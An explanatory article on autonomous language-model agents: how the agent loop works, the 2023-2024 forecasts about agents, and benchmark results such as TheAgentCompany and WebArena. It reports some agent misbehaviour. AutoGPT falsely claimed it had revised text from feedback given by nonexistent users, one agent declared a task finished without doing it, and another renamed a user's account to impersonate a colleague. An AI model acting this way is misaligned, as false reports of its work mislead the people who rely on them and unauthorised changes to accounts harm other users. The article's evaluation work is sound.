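# Autonomous generative AI agents: what was expected of them and what they could do in 2024

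## What is an autonomous generative agent, and how does it work?

An autonomous generative agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal set by a person, without that person approving each action. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, takes in text and generates more text. On its own it can't open a web page or pay for anything. In an agent, ordinary software turns some of the model's text into actions and passes the results back to the model. In 2023 and 2024 many people expected agents to take over much of the work people do at a computer.

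Suppose someone in Leeds has to attend a conference in Lisbon. If they ask a chatbot, it replies with text, such as which airlines fly the route, which districts are near the venue, or perhaps an itinerary, and they do the rest themselves. A copilot is an assistant inside the software they are already using. It might suggest dates while they look at a booking site, or summarise hotel reviews on request, but they still make the booking. An autonomous agent gets one instruction ("get me to the Lisbon conference and back for under £700") and then searches, compares the options, chooses and pays.

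### A matter of degree

The three versions differ in who sets the goal, who chooses the steps and who approves the actions. The traveller sets the goal in all three. With the chatbot and the copilot, the traveller also chooses the steps, but the agent's model chooses its own. Approval can vary separately from both, since a program might plan the whole trip and still ask for approval before each payment. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect, whereas with a human on the loop, the agent acts first and a person monitors or reviews its actions and can step in.

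Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely, and the car industry has a similar scale for self-driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels for language-model agents, each named after the role left to the user. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the Lisbon trip.

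| Level and user's role | Division of work | The Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reviews |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both carry out tasks; the user can take over | The agent compares flights while the user picks a hotel |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise | The agent asks whether a night flight is acceptable |
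| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or the action is risky | The agent asks for a yes before it pays |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes all the decisions; the user can only monitor | The user watches the confirmations arrive |

Feng and his co-authors place copilots at level 1. The border between a copilot and an autonomous agent isn't sharp, but it probably lies within levels 2 and 3. Other scales divide the range differently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for instance, has four levels, from assistance that needs the user's confirmation before any further action to "human-out-of-the-loop".

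Feng and colleagues add to the older scales the claim that autonomy is a design decision. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes it different from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

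*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, repeats from earlier work that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This presumably refers to agents that people could sensibly leave alone, which depends on capability as well as design. By the design definition, *Auto-GPT*, an agent that anyone could download in spring 2023, was already fully autonomous in its "continuous mode", which its early README (the instruction page) describes as running with no user authorisation at all. Its testers soon found, however, that it wasn't much use.

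### The loop

Nearly every agent of this kind runs the same loop. The software around the model, called the scaffold, first sends the model a text containing the person's goal and a list of available tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment form. If the model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request like "search flights, Manchester to Lisbon, 20 May", the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. Each pass, with one model call and one action, is called a step.

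A loop also needs a rule for stopping. Usually the model can choose a "finish" action when it has produced an answer, and the scaffold limits steps or spending in case it never does. The weakness of the finish action is that the model itself determines whether its work is done.

The model itself keeps no record of the task between calls. All it has to go on, beyond what it learned in training, is the text that the scaffold sends, and researchers write this text, the context, as a history:

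c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Each *o* is an observation, such as a search result or an error message, and each *a* is an action. The model's next action, a_t, depends on the history, c_t, which grows with every step. Models can accept only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called the context window. Developers measure it in tokens, or word fragments, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words. The version of GPT-4 that many early agents used had a window of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, which a few long web pages could fill.

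Scaffolds deal with the limit in two ways. The first is external memory, in which the scaffold saves notes and results outside the model and copies the relevant ones back into the context when needed. Early agents often kept these notes in a vector database, which stores each note as a list of numbers and retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the current query. The second is planning, in which the scaffold prompts the model to split the goal into sub-tasks, so that each call needs only the material for one of them. Both make the agent more dependent on the scaffold, because the model can't use a note that the scaffold fails to retrieve.

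Many agents inherited their format from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Before then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Some had models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, with no way to look anything up, while others had models issue actions without writing out any reasoning. *ReAct* interleaved the two. At any step the model could produce either an action or a "thought", which is free text that changes nothing in the outside world but is added to the context and so shapes what follows. In their main experiments, Yao and his colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt for Google's PaLM-540B to follow, without retraining it.

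For questions that required facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, the model could take three actions: search for a page, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer. The results were mixed. ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly on this test, HotpotQA, against 25.7% for acting without reasoning and 29.4% for reasoning without acting. The best method, at 35.1%, began with ReAct and, if that produced no answer within seven steps, switched to reasoning without acting and took the most common answer from repeated attempts. ReAct did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3% for reasoning without acting). Its largest gains came in a text-based game and a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points.

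The analysis of failures has probably stayed more useful than the scores. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers on HotpotQA by cause. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned and none of ReAct's, which suggests that access to a source keeps a model closer to the facts. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover.

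There is some doubt about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and found that the gains in tasks such as the text game came from how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even replacing a word with a synonym could disrupt the method. If that is right, ReAct is better evidence that a model can follow a demonstrated routine than that it can plan. This matters especially for general-purpose agents, because users give them tasks for which nobody has written an example.

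### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two free programs took this loop to a wide public in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video-game company called Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT (at first spelled Auto-GPT) on 30 March. In the same week Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, shared the prototype of BabyAGI. Nakajima had seen people treat ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company, as he told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

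BabyAGI copied Nakajima's own habits with a to-do list. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The script took the top task from the list, had the model carry it out and stored the result in a vector database. It then prompted the model to create new tasks based on that result, and prompted it again to put the list in order. This cycle repeated without end. The "agents" for execution, creation and prioritisation were one model given three different prompts, and the published version was 105 lines of code. Despite its reputation, Nakajima's original produced only text and took no action on the internet. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to a later version of the program, notes that without tools it makes a task list but gets no concrete results. Unlike the original, that version stopped when the list was empty or after a set number of rounds.

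AutoGPT chose its tasks one at a time. The user gave the agent a name, a role and some goals. At each step, the model filled in a fixed form with its thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism, followed by a command. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) shows one such step from an agent building a to-do-list website. The plan was to check for a newer version of the web framework, and the command was a Google search for it. AutoGPT could also handle files, run code and start further agents for sub-tasks. By default, it waited for the user to type "y" before each command, though the user could approve, say, the next hundred in advance.

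AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within seven days. GPT-4 was only weeks old, and AutoGPT let people use it to carry out tasks as well as write. The software was free to download, though users had to pay OpenAI's charges. People posted videos of agents that looked for sales leads or debugged software. The names also helped attract attention. A friend of Nakajima's had half-jokingly come up with "BabyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical system that could match people at any intellectual task.

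People who tried the programs on real tasks were less impressed. Avram Piltch spent a couple of weeks using both for his Tom's Hardware article *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* and could not find "a single practical use case" that they handled well. In his best session with AutoGPT, it took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for an invented company. He had specified that the company collected no user data, but the privacy policy listed personal data that it would collect. In another session, AutoGPT proposed testing a tutorial on a group of users and about ten seconds later reported that it had revised the text based on their feedback, although there were no users. Piltch asked BabyAGI for five tutorials, but it kept rewriting its list and going back to the first item until he shut it down.

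Others reported much the same. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* describes a developer's agent that was supposed to research the market for waterproof shoes but got sidetracked by shoelaces. Xiao collected accounts of agents that ran all night without finishing. One explanation was poor memory, since an agent that has lost the record of a finished task will do it again. But poor memory can't be the only cause, because ReAct's model repeated itself even with its full history in the context. Xiao blamed the short list of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts.

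Xiao estimated the cost of an agent by assuming that every step filled GPT-4's 8,000-token window, with 6,400 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand and 1,600 output tokens at $0.06 per thousand. That makes 28.8 cents a step, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. This is closer to a maximum than an average, since early steps have little history to send. The README of *Auto-GPT* put the cost of a full day of development at up to $20. Still, users paid for every step an agent repeated in a loop. They also paid in full again the next time they ran the same task, because AutoGPT could not save a successful chain of actions for reuse.

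This evidence is all anecdotal. It consists of a journalist's trial, some posts on Twitter, and an article on the website of Jina AI, which sells search tools to developers. Piltch was also a little unfair to complain that users had no chance to intervene midway, because the approval prompt in Xiao's printout accepts written feedback as well as a yes or a no. On the main point, though, the critics and the developers hardly disagreed. In his README, Richards called the program "just an experiment" and asked anyone who got it to work in a complex business setting to share the results.

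### How one early mistake spreads

The trace below is a made-up example for the Lisbon trip. The conference opens on 21 May, and the traveller wants to arrive the evening before.

1. The agent searches for the conference dates. The top result is last year's page, and the agent notes "opens 14 May, closes 16 May".
2. It searches for flights out on 13 May and back on 16 May, and selects a return fare of £180.
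3. It searches for hotels near the venue on those nights and selects a room for £390 in total.
4. It checks its work. The flight and hotel dates match the note, and £570 is within the budget.
5. It pays for both, neither of them refundable, and finishes with a message that the trip is booked.

Only the first step contains a mistake. Steps 2 to 5 are reasonable given the note, and the check in step 4 passes because it compares the bookings with the note rather than with the conference. A traveller using a copilot would have had a good chance of spotting the wrong week when choosing a flight. Tasks with more steps have more chances for an error like this one.

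### What had changed by late 2024

The loop was still the same at the end of 2024, but developers had improved several of its parts. In early AutoGPT, the prompt told the model to write its command in a set format, and a badly formed reply could make the step fail. In June 2023, OpenAI added tool calling to its programming interface, with models trained to produce tool calls, and its competitors followed. There was already some evidence from the ReAct experiments that training would help. After training on just 3,000 successful runs, a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 62 billion that was only given examples in its prompt.

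Context windows grew as well, from GPT-4's 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023 and a million or more in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. An agent could now keep the whole history of a fairly long task in view, and there was less need for the elaborate memory systems of 2023. (Xiao had thought the vector database excessive even then, since a plain search through an agent's few notes took under a second and each call to GPT-4 about ten.)

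In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer through its screen. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns a mouse movement, a click or some typing. Until then, agents could mostly use only services that a programmer had connected them to. An agent that can operate a screen can, in principle, use any program that a person can.

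Reasoning models arrived at about the same time. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024, having trained it to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. ReAct had needed worked examples to get a model to write out its thoughts, but o1 did so without them. A model that reasons at more length may be more likely to notice that a conference page is a year out of date. It also generates far more text at every step, which the user pays for. Fortune (2025) reported from Nvidia's developer conference that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented this increased use of tokens as a reason to expect more demand for computing power.

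## What were agents expected to do in 2024?

In late 2023, people making forecasts about agents often used the example of booking a trip. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, used it in *What to Expect in AI in 2024* (2023), a page of predictions published on 8 December by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He described 2023 as the year of chatting with an AI, when "you type something in and it types something back". He predicted that in 2024 agents would "get stuff done for you", such as making reservations, planning a trip and connecting to other services.

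### Forecasts for 2024 itself

Norvig didn't say how often this had to work, so his forecast is hard to judge. On the weakest reading, a single reservation made by an agent would be enough. A more useful reading is that by December 2024 an ordinary person could ask an agent to book a table or a trip, and it would succeed often enough for them to stop doing the booking themselves. The part about connecting to other services needed little more than what ChatGPT could already do by mid-2024. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) mentions that ChatGPT users could link their email accounts through a plugin from the automation company Zapier, although they had to confirm before it sent an email.

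A much stronger forecast came from Rahul, of the start-up AgentHub, one of eight developers and start-up founders Tizkova polled around the turn of the year for *AI Agents in 2024*. He expected browser agents to work "robustly and reliably", on their own, and at least as well as people for "90% of the things we spend our time with browsers doing", such as shopping on Amazon, posting to social media and handling email.

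This forecast could in principle be tested by recording how people spend their time in browsers, sampling tasks from that record, and giving the same tasks to agents and to people. The 90% is the share of browsing on which the agent has to match people, not the agent's success rate. Its success rate would have to be as high as a person's on each of those tasks, and most people who try to buy something on Amazon succeed nearly every time. "Reliably" also means that the agent has to succeed on repeated runs, not just once.

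Other answers to the poll were vaguer. Ted, of Rubric Labs, thought agents would "show results", and a respondent from OpenAI and the University of Waterloo expected them to work alongside people. Companies launching products in early 2024 made similar promises. Rabbit presented the r1 as a pocket device that would operate apps for its owner, and Cognition presented Devin as an "autonomous software engineer".

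In Deloitte's *2024 AI predictions*, a podcast episode from early 2024, the consultant Baris Sarer expected attention to move from chatbots to "end-to-end automations", in which software carries out a whole process. He didn't expect large-scale automation yet, only pilots and proofs of concept (small trials to find out whether an idea works), but he did expect companies to put copilots into production. He also predicted no effect on the size or make-up of the workforce in 2024, because job losses would require large-scale productivity gains and automation of whole processes, and the market wasn't ready for either.

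Sarer's prediction of a shift in focus is almost impossible to disprove, since a software company can shift its focus just by changing its marketing. The cautious half of his forecast is better because it would have been wrong if several large companies had handed whole departments to agents during 2024.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, writing on the same Stanford page as Norvig, predicted a similar limit. He expected companies to adopt AI en masse and the work of lawyers and others to change quite a bit within the year. But he wrote, "Rarely will it completely automate any job", because he thought AI would mostly add to what people could do.

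Norvig and Brynjolfsson could both be right, because Norvig was talking about tasks and Brynjolfsson about jobs, and a job usually contains many tasks. A travel agent, for example, makes reservations but also helps families whose flights have just been cancelled. Even Rahul's forecast is compatible with Brynjolfsson's, since the other 10% of browsing, plus everything done away from the browser, might be enough to keep a person employed. Brynjolfsson's forecast does conflict with the ambition of Max, of the start-up Basedash, who told Tizkova that his resolution for 2024 was to "render one job title obsolete with agents".

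### Ng's case for iteration

None of these forecasters gave much of a reason to expect the change in 2024 in particular, but Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, did. He predicted on 20 March, in his company's newsletter, The Batch (2024), that agent workflows would drive massive progress that year, "perhaps even more than the next generation of foundation models" (the large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which agents run). Two weeks earlier, he had told the newsletter's readers that he was seeing agents improve from month to month.

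Ng's letter, which also appeared as *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, compares the usual way of using a language model to asking someone to type an essay from beginning to end without pressing backspace. Models do remarkably well under this restriction, but people outline, look things up, draft, reread and revise, and a program can prompt a model to do the same. Ng describes four patterns for such programs. In reflection, the model checks its own work for faults. Tool use and planning are the techniques AutoGPT relied on. In multi-agent collaboration, several agents split up a task and discuss it.

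Ng's evidence came from HumanEval, a coding test that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced. Each of its 164 short, hand-written problems gives the model the first line of a function and a brief description of its purpose. The model's code counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests, 7.7 per problem on average. According to Ng, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems when used once and the stronger GPT-4 solved 67.0%, but GPT-3.5 "wrapped in an agent loop" solved up to 95.1%. On these numbers, adding a loop to GPT-3.5 raised its score by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 19 for switching to GPT-4.

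Ng didn't name the source of the 95.1%, but it was probably *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024), which had reported the same figure for the same model and test a month earlier. The paper's system, LDB, starts with a program that has failed one of the example tests in the problem description. It reruns the program, splits the run into small blocks and records the value of every variable after each block. The model then judges whether each block's values fit the description, and rewrites the program. LDB repeats these steps until the program passes the example tests, or stops after ten attempts. The score comes from a separate set of hidden tests.

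In the run that scored 95.1%, however, GPT-3.5 was debugging programs written by Reflexion, a stronger agent that ran on GPT-4, and 91.5% of those programs were already correct. When GPT-3.5 debugged its own programs, its score rose from 73.8% to 82.9%, still below the 87.2% that GPT-4 got without any debugging.

In April 2024, Kapoor and his colleagues at Princeton reran LDB and several rival agents five times each and published the average scores. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

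| HumanEval problems solved | Ng's letter | Zhong and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, used once | 48.1% | 73.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4, used once | 67.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-3.5, debugging its own programs | – | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-3.5, debugging Reflexion's programs | 95.1% (probably this set-up) | 95.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4, with up to five attempts | – | – | 93.2% |

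Ng's figures for the models used once are far lower than the others, probably because they come from older versions. This makes the loop look more powerful than it was. In both later comparisons, GPT-4 used once beat GPT-3.5 in a loop of its own. In the Princeton tests, GPT-4 used once even scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 working on Reflexion's programs, although the two tied in a check with older versions of the models.

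Iteration improved both models on the test Ng chose, but the results give little support to the claim that a weaker model in a loop can beat a stronger one used once. Using the weaker model in a loop could still save money. GPT-3.5 in the LDB loop cost $0.63 for the whole test, compared with $1.93 for GPT-4, and some developers might accept a lower score at a third of the price.

The source of the improvement is less clear. The last row of the table gives the results for a very simple program that asked GPT-4 for another attempt whenever its code failed an example test, with a little more randomness in the later attempts. It scored 93.3%, as high as the best of the sophisticated agents, and cost $2.45. LATS, the most elaborate agent, scored 88.0% and cost $134.50. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that reflection or debugging helps with code generation, though they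 thought such methods might help on harder problems.

Ng's evidence also does not come from the kind of agent that Norvig and Rahul had in mind. LDB's developers fixed the order of its stages, so the model never decides what to do next. LDB's results are evidence that feedback improves a model's code, but they have little bearing on whether a model can direct its own work.

### What a short coding problem leaves out

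HumanEval is a useful measure of whether a model can turn a short, clear description into a working function. When the model runs in a loop, the benchmark also measures whether it can use a failed test to correct its code. But the loop depends on having a test. The agent that booked Lisbon for the wrong week got no error message, because the airline accepted the booking. An agent also can't recover the money spent on a non-refundable fare, whereas a failed attempt at a HumanEval problem uses only a few more tokens.

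The problems also don't closely resemble professional programming. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) points out that developers write code inside a larger project, while each of these problems requires a single function. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) adds that automatic tests can't cleanly capture much of what people want from software. Some models' training data may also have included the answers. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites earlier findings that 8 to 18% of HumanEval overlaps directly with training data.

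Tests like this can also understate how useful a model is, because they exclude human help. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. However, this result supports copilots more than autonomous agents.

According to *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026), the best models all score above 90% on HumanEval, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

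Judging Ng's forecast would require separating the year's progress from workflows and its progress from better models. OpenAI's o1 made that harder because its long reasoning came from the model itself, not from a workflow around it. *Agents Ascendant*, DeepLearning.AI's review of 2024, counted o1 and its competitors as part of the move to agents and said, "The agentic era is upon us!" If a better model also counts as a success for workflows, it's hard to see what could have proved Ng wrong.

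### Forecasts with later deadlines

Bill Gates expected agents to take longer. In a blog post of 9 November 2023, he called software "still pretty dumb" and predicted that this would change completely within five years (reported the next day in Taylor, 2023, *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*). People would tell their device what they wanted in everyday language. They would no longer need different apps for different tasks, as The Decoder also reported.

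Gates expected agents to be better than chatbots mainly because they would learn about their users. A chatbot could find hotels within a budget, but an agent would also have learned what time of year its user travels and whether they like to return to the same places, and it would book restaurants to suit them. In 2023, getting this service meant paying a travel agent. If a user's friend had just had surgery, the agent would offer to send flowers and then order them. Gates expected competition among the many companies working on agents to make them very cheap.

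Gates wrote that anyone online "will be able to have" an assistant, although the headline of Taylor's article refers to an assistant for everyone. His forecast is about availability, so it doesn't depend on how many people want one. It will have come true if, by November 2028, an ordinary internet user can cheaply get a single assistant that works across their apps, learns their habits and acts for them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had made much the same prediction in September 2023. Gates has since become gloomier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that he had warned AI would inevitably cause mass job losses if nobody addressed the problem.

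On 21 October 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. It reasoned that agents offered a "virtual workforce" to companies whose IT chiefs wanted higher productivity.

Gartner's announcement didn't define a decision, and the size of the change it forecast depends heavily on the definition. Suppose 100 office workers make 50 decisions each per day, or 5,000 in total, and their employer adds an agent that sorts 900 incoming emails a day into folders. If each email counts as a decision, the agent makes 900 out of 5,900, or just over 15%. The forecast would then have come true in that office, although nobody had handed over anything important. If only choices such as whom to hire or which supplier to use count, 15% would be a radical change in how companies work.

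Deloitte made a forecast in November 2024 that is easier to check. It expected 25% of companies using generative AI to launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025, rising to 50% in 2027. A survey could settle this, but the forecast is easy to meet because a company counts even if its trial fails. Deloitte reported that only 30% of generative AI pilots reached full production. If agents did no better and each company ran one pilot, at most 7.5% of these companies would have an agent in regular use from the pilots forecast for 2025, and 15% from those forecast for 2027.

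Deloitte was optimistic mostly because it saw demand for agents. The world has over 1.25 billion knowledge workers, Deloitte reckoned their productivity had stagnated, and many employers couldn't find enough of them. Older automation software tends to fail when a process is ambiguous or has several steps, and Deloitte expected agents built on language models to be more flexible. Investors had put over $2 billion into agent start-ups in two years. This explains why companies would want agents that work, but it is weaker evidence that agents would work. Deloitte itself warned that for businesses "Getting the job right most of the time isn't enough" and that nobody knew when agents would become reliable.

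### Who had something to sell

Most of these forecasters had a commercial interest in agents. Tizkova's poll appeared on the blog of E2B, which sells a cloud service for running agents, and most of the people she asked were building AI products. Ng wrote in his letter that AI Fund, his investment firm, was already using the four patterns, and DeepLearning.AI offers courses on agent tools. Gartner announced its forecast at its own conference and offered clients a fuller report. Deloitte sells advice to the companies whose behaviour it was predicting. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which was already promoting Copilot. Norvig and Brynjolfsson, by contrast, spoke as Stanford academics.

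People with something to sell weren't always more optimistic, and Sarer was among the most cautious of them. Still, a consultancy arguably does best when its clients believe that agents are coming soon and that they themselves aren't ready. Deloitte's November 2024 forecast came with advice to prepare now. Commercial interests may have affected what the firms chose to count more than how optimistic they were. The numbers of pilots and automated decisions can rise without any agent finishing a piece of work that someone would otherwise have had to do.

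Researchers had less to gain from talking agents up, though some of them presumably worked for AI companies. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One of the 39 tasks they asked about was for AI to build a payment processing site from scratch without human help, and the combined forecast gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to, so the forecast could come true without anyone selling or building such an agent. A 50% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, so judging the forecasters' accuracy would take many such forecasts.

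Grace and colleagues also warned that experts in AI aren't necessarily experts in forecasting, and the answers varied a lot with the wording of the questions. Respondents asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away on average. Those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Still, the surveyed researchers as a group gave agents an even chance of building a website by 2028, while Rahul expected agents to take over most of what people do in a browser by the end of 2024.

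## How much office and web work could agents finish alone?

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) tested agents as office workers in a simulated software firm. The best agent fully completed 42 of the 175 tasks, or 24%. Other tests from 2023 and 2024 covered websites and whole desktops, and two of these also measured how well people did.

### A simulated software company

The firm, TheAgentCompany, makes databases and AI software. The agent works there as an employee, with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can also use four internal websites: GitLab for code, Plane for tracking projects, ownCloud for documents and spreadsheets, and RocketChat for messages. The researchers hosted all four on their own machines, using free software, so every test could start from the same state.

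The agent's seventeen colleagues are language models too. Each has a name, a job and a list of responsibilities, and some tasks require information that only a colleague can give.

Xu and colleagues chose the tasks by searching O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, for jobs that many people do and that pay well. They excluded physical work such as nursing and chose a software company as the setting, which let them include managerial and financial tasks too. Twenty students, software engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours writing the tasks and the programs that grade them.

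Each task has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint is worth a number of points. The agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. There is also a score that gives credit for partial work:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

Here F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 if it didn't. One task, worth 8 points, concerns a sprint, which is a short period of planned work on a software project. In the worked example, the agent moved the unfinished items to the next sprint (2 of 2 points) and told the people responsible (1 of 1). It then downloaded the project's code but failed to run a script on it (1 of 2). It never wrote the report (0 of 2) or revised it after the manager's comments (0 of 1). The agent earned 4 of the 8 points, for a score of 0.25. The last point adds far more than the others, raising the score from 0.44 to 1.

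### What the agents finished

The first version of the paper compared ten models, all running in the OpenHands scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, fully completing 24.0% of tasks and scoring 34.4% with partial credit. It took about 29 steps and $6.34 per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash fully completed 11.4% and GPT-4o 8.6%.

The formula implies that Claude earned an average of about 45% of the available points per task, but only about 27% on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures probably weren't near misses.

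Including the cost of failed attempts, Claude cost about $26 for each task it completed, GPT-4o $15 and Gemini 2.0 Flash $7. But a firm using the cheaper models would have had many more unfinished tasks to deal with.

The results varied a lot between departments:

| Department | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with partial credit | GPT-4o, fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
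| Project management | 28 | 35.7% | 51.3% | 17.9% |
| Software development | 69 | 30.4% | 38.0% | 13.0% |
| Human resources | 29 | 24.1% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 12.5% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0% |
| Administration | 15 | 0% | 11.6% | 6.7% |

Agents did better at software development than at tasks like filling in a spreadsheet, though most people would expect software development to be harder because it takes more training. Xu and colleagues suggest that this results from how companies develop models. Well-known tests such as HumanEval and SWE-bench reward coding, and models can train on a great deal of public code, whereas firms keep their accounts and administrative records private.

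This explanation doesn't account for project management, which had the highest completion rate. The software that a task required also seems to have mattered. Claude completed 41.2% of the tasks that involved Plane and 31.0% of those that involved GitLab, but only 21.5% of those with RocketChat and 10.0% of those with ownCloud. Administrative and financial work often meant filling in spreadsheets, reading scanned images and collecting information from several people. Chance could also have a large effect on the results for smaller departments. Claude's 8.3% in finance is one task out of twelve, and three weaker models each completed one administrative task while Claude completed none.

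A later experiment supports the idea that the websites were part of the problem. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same tasks so that agents could call a separate tool for each operation, such as merging a code change, instead of clicking through a browser. Across six models, performance rose by an average of 13.79 points and costs fell by 54% when the agent received exactly the tools it needed. But choosing the tools in advance does some of the agent's planning. When agents had to find their own tools among more than 18,000, the gain was 5.39 points.

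For ownCloud, the new tools did little more than upload and download files, and agents often edited the spreadsheets with Python code. So some of the agents' apparent weakness at office work in 2024 came from difficulty using office websites.

### How they failed

Xu and colleagues describe several mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. When ownCloud showed a pop-up advertising its mobile app, agents got stuck because they didn't click the "x" to close it. Another agent had to write its answers to a Microsoft Word file, "answer.docx", but saved them as plain text under that name.

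One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi from the front-end team. The agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. (Alex had her job wrong, too. According to the company's staff list she is the human resources manager, so the simulated colleagues weren't entirely reliable either.)

In one case, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to question on RocketChat, so it changed another user's name to that person's. This is worse than getting stuck behind a pop-up, because anyone who later searched for the name could find the wrong user and might not notice.

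### What the 24% does and doesn't measure

Xu and colleagues list several limits of their test. Because programs had to grade the tasks, most are fairly straightforward, and none involves creative work such as thinking up a new product. The team drew the tasks mostly from its own knowledge of such workplaces, and a different scaffold might have produced different scores. They also warn that results on single tasks don't show that agents could take over a whole job.

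The most important gap is a human baseline, which the team didn't have the resources to collect. A new employee might also fail some of these tasks if they could ask only chatbots for help, though it seems unlikely that a competent one would fail three quarters of them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also played the colleagues and marked the work that simple programs couldn't assess. This may have given Claude a small advantage as an agent, although simple programs did most of the marking.

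### Websites and desktops

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on working websites built for the purpose: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management site. The researchers chose these types after looking through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. The 812 tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and asking on a forum whether you need a car in New York.

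The best agent in the original paper, running on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of the tasks and completed 78.24% of those.

The initial instructions told GPT-4 to stop if it judged a task impossible, and it wrongly classed 54.9% of the feasible tasks as impossible. Without this instruction, its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, although it recognised fewer of the impossible tasks. GPT-4 was also inconsistent across similar tasks. Many of the tasks were variations on a template, and GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of the 61 templates analysed.

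Scores on WebArena rose quickly in 2024. *WebOperator* (2025) lists two agents from that year, AWM at 35.5% and ScribeAgent at 53.0%. AWM still used GPT-4, so much of its improvement presumably came from a better scaffold.

Desktop work was harder. In April 2024, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents control of a whole computer through its mouse and keyboard and tested them on 369 tasks in programs such as a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. The best agent, which used GPT-4 and received a text description of the items on the screen, completed 12.24% of the tasks. Agents that received only screenshots completed at most 5.80%.

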